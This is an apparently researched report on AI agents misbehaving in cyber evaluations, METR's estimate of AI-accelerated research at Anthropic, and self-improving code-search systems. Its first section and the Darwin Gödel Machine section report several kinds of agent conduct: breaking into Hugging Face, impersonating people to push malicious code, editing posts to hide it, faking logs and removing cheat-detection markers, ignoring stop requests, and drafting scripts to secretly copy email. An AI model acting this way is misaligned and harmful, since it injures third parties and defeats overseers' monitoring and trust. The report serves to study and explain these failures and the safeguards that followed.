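|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| The other five | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| **All** | **122** | **10** | **8%** | **19** |

The average is 0.16 actions per run, but most of the actions came from one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The 8% rate is therefore weak evidence of how often agents misbehave outside this test. The other five models averaged about nine runs each, which is too few to show that they are safe.

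In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, though it says some attempts nearly succeeded.

This is a more serious kind of deception than the investigators found in the Hugging Face case. The agents there worked hard to fake the records of their own actions, but they did so to mislead an automatic scorer. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the full report, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

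In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months afterwards. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing. According to Inc. Russia, he cites at least 80 incidents in the complaint and says that most had never become public. OpenAI denies neglecting safety and says that all the large developers face the same risks. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

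### Faulty tests or faulty models

The incidents seem unlikely to have been a stunt to show off powerful products, as some commentators wondered, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Hugging Face discovered the attack itself and went to the authorities before OpenAI came forward, and AISI, which has no product to sell, found the same kind of behaviour.

The tests are more plausibly to blame. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. At AISI, a mistake in some prompts led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without going beyond its assignment. AISI had also never told its agents what they were not allowed to do on the internet.

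Impossible tasks helped cause the misbehavior, but they do not explain all of it. Some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly, and OpenAI's agents had explicit instructions about the permitted method. An employee given an impossible assignment normally reports that it can't be done. Ordinary work is full of badly specified tasks, so an agent is not very safe if it behaves safely only when the task is well designed.

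Most of the evidence fits an agent pursuing its assigned goal by any available means. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). AISI likewise says its agents acted to complete the task. For example, the most active organiser on OpenAI's message board had hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the program it had to break into. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, which would be odd if it had wanted power over Hugging Face for its own sake.

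Training probably strengthened this habit. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to its internal model, and that the training rewarded the cheating.

Pursuit of the assigned goal does not explain the volunteers, however, because an agent that cared only about its own score would not have ended its run early for agents with other tasks. Some volunteers had concluded that their own score was already lost, so they risked little by helping, but others shared discoveries with no expected benefit to themselves. OpenAI thinks this came from training agents to work in teams, and that agents also picked up goals from one another without questioning them.

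This is closer to a goal of the agents' own than anything in Project Vend, because no prompt asked for it and it went against instructions. The tendency also outlasted individual agents. After OpenAI unknowingly wiped an earlier message board in the first week of July, new agents with no memory of it set up another within days. But that shows a habit in the model's weights that reappears under similar conditions, rather than new agents continuing a plan the old ones had made.

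Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports a smaller incident that is harder to explain, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. An agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects this was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read, but is not sure. The case shows that developers cannot always explain what their agents do, but it is not evidence that the agent had a secret purpose.

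### How far from dangerous autonomy

The agents showed initiative, since nobody told them to contact one another or to attack Hugging Face. They also coordinated for days, dividing up the work, handing projects to successors with larger budgets and setting rules for pausing one another's experiments. But they often coordinated poorly, blocking each other's work and ignoring requests to stop, and they never managed to fool the scorer. Even so, Wijk and colleagues think the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have.

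This is hard to reconcile with LeCun's view that language models cannot plan. His point about memory is better supported, since the agents depended on written notes, but those notes were enough for a multi-day attack. The attack did real damage, though far from a catastrophe.

The agents are not known to have gained lasting independence. They ran on computers that OpenAI controlled and paid for, did not support themselves financially, and each stopped when its run ended. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face has reported that an agent copied its own weights to an outside machine. Nobody has shown that the agents had a long-term aim beyond passing tests and helping each other pass.

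Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, called the July events a "significant loss of control" and said that agents had taken over a large part of OpenAI. OpenAI's narrower account describes full administrator access to one research cluster. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI failed to direct or constrain its agents for more than a week. It could apparently stop them once it knew what was happening, but that ability offers little protection when nobody is monitoring the agents.

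The incidents support Narayanan and Kapoor's case for ordinary safeguards. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The company found that ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. Its existing system for monitoring chains of thought would also have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had not applied either protection to the original tests.

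Their expectation that developers will act on early failures held up less well. In late May, a team at OpenAI had seen an agent using an improvised message board, and on 5 July other staff had dealt with an outage caused by agents. The company resumed testing two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists further warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The Hugging Face attack could reasonably be counted as the early failure, since the harm was limited and OpenAI then changed its practices, but those changes came only after another company had been harmed.

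Conversation with a model is poor evidence of what it will do as an agent with tools and several days to work. GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available and also took part in the attack. Someone who had only chatted with it would have seen a helpful assistant that had its safeguards on, no other agents to talk to and no impossible task to complete. The claim that chatbots are far from dangerous autonomy is true in a narrow sense, because a chatbot can only reply. The claim that current agents are far from surviving on their own would be much easier to defend.

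### What the developers changed

OpenAI deactivated the internal model and paused some of its training. The company now monitors the chains of thought of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. If a severe alert goes off and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI is also training models to report impossible tasks, stop safely and distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. AISI is restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and checking that each of its tasks has a legitimate solution.

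In November, OpenAI also agreed to let four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, study its unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. According to Inc. Russia, Apollo can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons.

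## How much AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI

When OpenAI made that agreement, METR had just finished a comparable study at Anthropic, though on self-improvement rather than misbehaviour. It examined how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the development of their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This is the best outside evidence so far on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development, but outsiders can check very little of it.

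### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic showed them test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staff surveys, counts of code written, and internal documents about research that AI had done by itself. METR's staff also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

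The result depends heavily on the unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October.

In return for access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on removed information. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

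So readers have to take the word of a well-informed source, and there are some reasons to do so. METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to models and free use of them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his newsletter, thezvi, that METR's team hadn't expected to find much acceleration. However, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that same month, which gave it mixed interests, since fast progress attracts investors but also alarms regulators.

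Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted in a statement that the redactions make METR's work harder to check (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though by how much was hard to determine. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

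### The index behind the estimate

To measure progress, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research organisation, built the original to put models on one scale even when they have taken different tests. It assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty:

$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

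C is the capability of model m, D is the difficulty of test b, and a is how sharply scores on that test rise as models improve. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. If two models took different tests, the calculation can still compare them through other models that took both tests. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's.

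METR found that Anthropic's models climbed this scale 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the year to October 2026 "as they did between October 2023 and October 2025".

The interval covers only the uncertainty in fitting the scores. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it "would not be surprised" if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This wider range is a judgement rather than a statistical result, and some people on the project disagreed with the conclusion. When METR included all developers, the estimate was only 1.4 times, so Anthropic's figure does not represent the whole industry.

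Anthropic had published lower estimates. It put the acceleration at 1.5 or more in its document on Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and at 1.7 in the one on Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. Someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise little change in pace.

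The estimated acceleration also depends on the starting period. METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 30% higher than METR measured, for example, an acceleration of 1.9 times would shrink to about 1.5 times.

The index may exaggerate progress too, because it favours work that software can check. But METR also lists reasons the estimate could be too low. Some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and the index has at times grown more slowly than the models' effects on real work.

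### How much of it comes from AI

METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. Progress in AI comes partly from larger training runs, and Anthropic was still adding computing power, but METR did not find that this growth had sped up enough to explain the change.

Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. By October 2026, METR believed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. It guessed about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty, and the main evidence for that guess is redacted.

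That 80% is a share of the extra speed, not of Anthropic's total progress. If the old rate is 1, the extra speed is 0.9, and AI would account for 80% of that, or 0.72. The remaining 0.18 would come from other causes. On this simple reckoning, Anthropic would be moving at 1.18 times its old rate without help from AI, and AI would raise that to 1.9, an increase of about 60%.

Employees told METR that AI was mainly speeding up their own work. METR found that AI was not yet making highly significant contributions to the key stages of training by itself, but saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Programs such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve can search for better code with little supervision, but running a search that people have set up is far from deciding how to train the next model.

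The finding therefore fits the lowest level of self-improvement, in which models help researchers, who still make the decisions, though the size of the effect is unusual.

### Why a 12-fold gain for staff can mean a doubling overall

Anthropic's employees report much larger effects than METR does. In informal Slack polls, those using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the figure staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

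METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample and for the coarseness and framing of its questions. People find it hard to judge productivity gains accurately. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that the surveys may mostly capture "vibes", and that an outside party should question the staff instead.

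Even if the 12-fold figure were accurate, it would not contradict a doubling overall. Here is an illustration. Suppose that AI makes a share p of the necessary work s times faster, that the rest takes as long as before, and that the two parts cannot overlap. The overall speed-up is:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If AI does 52% of the work 12 times faster, that part takes 4.3% of the original total time. The other 48% is unchanged. The whole job takes 52.3% of the time it used to, which is a speed-up of 1.9. The result for other shares looks like this:

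| Share of the work that goes 12 times faster | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 |
| 52% | 1.9 |
| 73% | 3.0 |
| 90% | 5.7 |
| 100% | 12 |

The first three rows happen to cover METR's range from 1.3 to 3. The formula shows how much the overall speedup depends on the work that AI does not speed up, such as waiting for an experiment to finish. It doesn't show that AI speeds up 52% of the work at Anthropic, which nobody has measured. If p were 52%, an infinitely fast model would raise the overall speedup only from 1.9 to 2.1. Bringing AI into the remaining work would help far more, and automating the last few tasks would help the most.

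Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a similar gap between the two numbers by another route. She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report. Her argument has three steps:

1. Capability depends on training compute and on the quality of the software and methods that use it. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, the methods must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra puts the necessary increase at 2 to 3 times. For example, if methods used to supply 60% of progress, they must now improve 2.7 times as fast, because 0.4 + 0.6 × 2.7 is about 2.
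2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a common economic model where the two are equally important, output grows with the square root of labour. To make methods improve 2 to 3 times as fast, labour has to be 4 to 9 times as productive.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the new pace for months, the gain in labour has to keep growing, and Cotra estimates that it must now be around 10-fold.

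Her result is close to the 12-fold gain that staff reported. This is reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the model is flexible enough to fit a range of answers. The model also assumes that labour can partly make up for scarce computing power. In the first illustration it could not, and slow experiments limited overall progress.

An estimate from earlier in 2026 shows how sensitive these calculations are. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up at a factor of 1.6 for engineering work but only 1.15 to 1.2 for AI progress as a whole. Much as in Cotra's estimate, the reasoning was that engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one of the inputs to better methods, and better methods account for only part of progress.

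A third measure is the amount of code engineers produce. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June, reported that the company's engineers were contributing eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), writing for himself rather than for METR, estimated what this figure would imply if each line were as good as before and no wordier. In every model he tried, a researcher's total output more than doubled. In the square-root type of model, for example, eight times the code would double a researcher's output if coding mattered half as much as the rest of the job.

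Kwa's conclusion depends mostly on the assumption about quality, and language models are often wordy. Some of his colleagues disagreed with the conclusion. He also writes in his note that Claude checked the mathematics and that no second person did.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters in practice because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to what its models can do, includes a threshold based on a doubling. In Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the company crosses the threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress" when it sees, or expects to see, capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing power or other resources.

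Anthropic said in a filing before its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's overall judgement that the rate has about doubled supports her, as does its view that AI causes most of the acceleration.

These numbers aren't enough to tell whether Anthropic has reached the doubling described in its policy. The best estimate is slightly under two, and the interval extends well to either side. The policy also calls for a comparison with the *fastest* sustained rate of progress before AI was helping, while METR used a period that may have been unusually slow. But the policy counts what Anthropic expects as well as what it has observed, so if Anthropic sees its progress speeding up, it may have to act before it measures a full doubling. McCandlish said Anthropic's own analysis would cover where it stands against the policy.

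A similar disagreement had already arisen over Anthropic's August risk report, which covered models up to 15 July. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section*, published alongside the main assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low. But METR found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by that date. According to KSL, METR judged that the public version of the risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

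The report did contain signs of a change. Model 2 scored 62.8% on Anthropic's test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. The scores had not been rising steadily, since Mythos 5 was newer than Mythos Preview but scored lower.

### Work that Claude leads and tasks that OpenAI's agents complete

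Anthropic has also measured who does the work, which an estimate of overall speed does not show. In September, it published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude takes the main role while people supervise. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

This is more direct evidence of how much human work is left, and the rise is steep. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the result depends on how one distinguishes leading from assisting. The index also doesn't measure how important the work is. If Claude leads a quarter of the work and people make the decisions about the most valuable parts of training, both the 26% and METR's finding about autonomous contributions can be correct.

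Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads research inside Anthropic by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Claude's share of the work can rise quickly while easier tasks remain and then slow down. The forecast assumes Claude will take over the difficult quarter of the work as readily as it took over the first quarter, and six months of data cannot show whether it will.

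OpenAI instead measures how often its agents succeed at research tasks of a given length. It reported on 18 November that their success rate had risen from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents still failed at most tasks in both groups, but their success rate had risen proportionally more on the longer ones.

A task could count as a success even if people helped the agent. OpenAI said in September that people had stepped in during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. It also said that people still set its research priorities, even though it had just announced that it had an "automated research intern". Such an intern carries out a well-defined piece of research that someone else has chosen and that would take a skilled person a few days.

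OpenAI has also rated its model GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement under its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. In the April 2025 version, High means that the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The next level, "Critical", applies if AI can fully automate the research, or if a company makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

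Anthropic's threshold is therefore a doubling of progress, while OpenAI's top level is a fivefold increase or full automation. A laboratory where METR found the same result as at Anthropic could cross Anthropic's threshold and remain far below OpenAI's top level. Both companies also rate themselves, and no outside group has published an assessment of OpenAI's acceleration with the kind of access METR had at Anthropic.

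### When the loop would sustain itself

A doubling is a large change, but it could be a single step up to a faster, steady pace. Recursive self-improvement in the strong sense would require each round of progress to make the next one quicker. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill discussed this condition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a note METR published in July. The note is about a new paper that models whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain acceleration.

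A simplified model of this type shows what the answer depends on. Better AI makes research labour more productive, which pushes progress forward. Each further improvement is also harder to find than the last, which holds it back. Write A for the quality of AI methods, and suppose that computing power and the number of researchers stay fixed. The growth rate of A is then proportional to:

$$A^{\,\alpha\gamma - \beta}$$

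γ is how strongly better methods raise the productivity of labour, α is how much labour matters compared with computing power for experiments, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If αγ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up by itself. If it is smaller, growth slows down unless people keep adding resources.

Take an invented case in which every doubling of A makes labour twice as productive, and labour and experiments matter equally. Research then goes 1.41 times as fast after each doubling. If the next doubling requires 1.3 times as much research, it arrives sooner than the last one did. If it requires 1.6 times as much, it arrives later:

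| Doubling | Time needed if each takes 1.3 times as much research | Time needed if each takes 1.6 times as much research |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 5.5 months | 6.8 months |
| Third | 5.1 months | 7.7 months |
| Fourth | 4.7 months | 8.7 months |

AI is equally helpful in both columns, so the loop can die out even when AI provides a large boost. Whether it does depends on how fast ideas run out. In the left-hand column, progress would in theory speed up without limit, but a real laboratory would eventually run short of chips, electricity or useful data.

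METR looked for such limits and "did not see evidence for significant bottlenecks" in methods, computing power or data over the next 12 months. It said that its understanding had changed several times during the study and that it was not confident in this conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks, so the public cannot see the evidence that would help most to distinguish between the two columns.

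The 1.9 figure doesn't distinguish between them either, because it compares one average rate with another. A self-sustaining loop would make the rate keep rising within the later period, and METR did see hints of this in some measures. Cotra's third step also gives a reason to take even a constant rate seriously, because if ideas are getting harder to find, research must keep getting more productive just to hold the pace. That is right, but the pace would then fall back if the gains from new models stopped growing.

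### The dispute over an "intelligence explosion"

Naam, who had argued that METR's time horizons overstate what agents do in real work, questioned in September whether an intelligence explosion was under way. He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If AI were already driving a runaway process inside the laboratories, one would expect early signs of it in those results.

METR's report gave Naam's opponents a strong counterargument. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, observed that the acceleration is visible only when one includes the models that companies keep for themselves. OpenAI's November figures also show an upward trend. On the narrower question of whether AI research has sped up, Naam's case is weaker than it was in September.

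Some of his supporters' doubts remain, however. The answer rests on unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test, and on an index that favours tasks whose results can be checked. Faster research is also not the same as an intelligence explosion, so Naam could accept everything in METR's report and still hold that progress will settle at the new rate.

Cotra and Mowshowitz go much further. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Mowshowitz says much the same of full recursive self-improvement, and thinks it would most likely end in disaster. Cotra calls METR's report the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years, more important than the attack on Hugging Face.

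The whole disagreement is about her "if". To get from a doubling to superintelligence in a year, AI would have to take over the work that people at Anthropic still do, including choosing which research to pursue. On METR's longer tasks, described earlier, models were weakest at this kind of judgement. Models might learn it quickly, as they have learned other things that sceptics thought were out of reach. But the past year's speed-up came mostly from AI helping people who already had that judgement, so it is limited evidence of how fast research would go without them.

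## Programs that search for better AI code

Several methods for automatically improving AI code are public, unlike the redacted evidence from Anthropic, so it is easier to see how much a program can do without people. In most of them, a language model proposes many changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes.

### How AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's training

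Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain that a person defines "what" to achieve and the system works out "how". A search has five steps:

1. A person supplies a working program, which can be crude, and marks the parts that may change. The person also writes an evaluation function, which runs a program and returns a score.
2. The system picks an earlier program from its database, plus a few others for inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
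3. A language model replies with edits to the code. DeepMind used a fast Gemini model to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce occasional better ones.
4. The system applies the edits and runs the evaluation function. It can begin with cheap tests, so that bad candidates don't waste computing time.
5. The new program goes into the database with its score, and the cycle repeats. The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the top scorers, because a mediocre program may contain an idea that proves useful later.

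DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs one operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies matrices (large grids of numbers) during Gemini's training. It divides each multiplication into smaller pieces, and its speed depends on how well the size of the pieces suits the matrix and the chip. AlphaEvolve searched for better rules for choosing that size, scoring each candidate by the kernel's running time on real chips. The search used half of the collected matrix shapes, and DeepMind kept the other half to test the result.

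The new rules made the kernel 23% faster on average but cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%, because the kernel accounts for a small part of training. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes 1/1.23, or 81%, of its former time, a saving of 19%. If that saving cut the total by 1%, the kernel must have taken about 5% of training time (0.19 × 0.05 ≈ 0.01). Even an infinitely fast kernel would therefore have saved only about 5%. This principle, known as Amdahl's law, also explains why a 12-fold gain for Anthropic's staff could mean only a doubling overall.

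Cutting Gemini's training time by 1% saves a lot of money, but it is a small step towards self-improvement. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of that size, nearly all of which would have to come from other parts of the process. Novikov and colleagues say the search also replaced several months of engineers' work with days of automated experiments, though Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives weeks instead of months.

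Novikov and colleagues describe this as Gemini optimising its own training, and they found that AlphaEvolve works better with stronger models. This feedback loop is weak because training a model 1% faster doesn't make it any better at proposing code, and people at DeepMind decide what to do with the time saved.

The method works on many other problems. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, from 1969. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, so the approach does not seem to depend on anything secret at Google.

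### An agent that rewrites its own harness

The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from May 2025, applies this kind of search to an agent's own code. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested changes instead and kept many variants of the agent, as evolution does.

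The system starts with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and view or overwrite whole files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent reads the logs of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The modified agent then takes a coding test. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

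After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agents could replace a single passage in a file instead of overwriting the whole file, and could attempt a task several times and choose the best result.

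All of these changes were to the harness, and the weights of the underlying models stayed frozen. People chose the tests and wrote the rules for selecting agents. The first agent was deliberately basic, which left plenty of easy improvements. The final agent roughly matched the best open-source agent that people had designed for SWE-bench, but it did not match the best closed ones.

The improvements carried over to another model and another benchmark. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19% in the original harness and 59.5% in the evolved one. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score.

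In a comparison run, the original agent, rather than its improved descendants, made all the changes, and progress soon levelled off. This is the most important result for the question of self-improvement because it suggests that agents that were better at coding were also better at improving agents, as recursive self-improvement requires.

However, a better harness can improve a fixed model's results only so much. Anthropic reports that models went from low single digits on SWE-bench to nearly the highest possible score in two years. Most of that progress probably came from new models, which people trained, since Zhang and colleagues note that better models now need simpler harnesses.

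### Results that only looked like success

Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine also sometimes wrote fake logs of passed tests without running any tests. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that the fake log stayed in the agent's context, so the agent proceeded as if its changes had passed.

Zhang and colleagues tried to solve this problem with the search itself. The harness added markers whenever a tool really ran. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool instead of using it. Agents could score up to 2 points for avoiding this. One agent made real progress and scored 1.67. Another scored 2 after only two modifications, but it had removed the markers, against instructions, so the detector had nothing to find. The researchers discovered this because the archive records every change.

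The fake solution therefore ranked above the best legitimate one. Hiding the checking code from the agents made such cheating less common but did not prevent it. Sakana AI had a similar problem with an earlier system that searched for faster kernels. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), the company reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times, but some of the kernels turned out to be bogus because the system had found a way to cheat the test.

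### Larger gains in 2026

Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

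This is a large improvement between models on the same task, but Anthropic warns that the 52-fold figure does not mean real training would go 52 times faster. The result depends on how inefficient the starting code is. AlphaEvolve gained only 23% on a kernel that experts had already tuned, so the two figures are weak evidence of which system is better. A person given a month would presumably also achieve a speedup of well over four times.

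Anthropic also had a group of Claude agents study how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000. If the researchers worked normal weeks, the agents had about ten times as many working hours. The agents designed all the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, which limits its practical value.

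*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists other searches of this kind. In AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's "autoresearch", an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small model, and each short trial gets an automatic score. The company Prime Intellect reported that its agents beat a human baseline at speeding up the training of another small model.

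Other researchers have extended the Darwin Gödel Machine. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents, another successor, can also edit the procedure by which it modifies itself, which people would otherwise have fixed in advance.

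### What happened without an automatic score

All of these searches used an automatic score as their target, but Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research that has no such score. They gave the agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works on tables of data receives data unlike the kind it was built to handle. Neither paper was public yet, so the answers could not have been online or in the training data.

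The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors. The original researchers then reviewed its paper as they would a conference submission.

The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines, although nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. But the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to poorly chosen data, obscure writing and conclusions that the evidence did not support. In the second study, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked and concluded that no such signal would help, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

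Most of the failures came from poor judgement. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers repeatedly criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of reconsidering their approaches. However, they did not fake results, and they gave up attractive claims that their experiments contradicted.

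Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kapoor and his colleague Narayanan had already argued in print that AI will change the world more slowly than many expect. But the team seems to have treated the agents fairly. It gave them an extra day and asked them to rewrite unclear drafts. It also repeated one study with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and found nearly all the same problems. Conference reviewing is unreliable, but these papers were not borderline, and newer models would have to improve considerably to reverse the verdicts.

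### Why the score matters so much

As Lean does in mathematics, a cheap and reliable test lets a system succeed even if most of its ideas are bad. Suppose that one proposed change in 1,000 is a real improvement. The chance of finding at least one in 5,000 proposals is:

$$1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 99\%$$

Suppose that the test also wrongly passes 1% of the bad proposals. The search would then produce about five real improvements and 50 false ones, so only one in 11 of the apparent successes would be real. A longer search would find more of both without improving that ratio. It might even make things worse, since the highest-scoring proposal could be a false one, as it was in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

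The time needed for testing also matters. A computer can time a kernel quickly, and AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing to test each candidate. Properly reviewing a research paper takes an expert much longer than timing a kernel takes a computer. An expert who reviewed one paper a day would need about 20 years of work to review 5,000.

In open-ended research, people must decide what would count as success before they can write a test for it. Even AlphaEvolve's users face this problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead the system to valid solutions.

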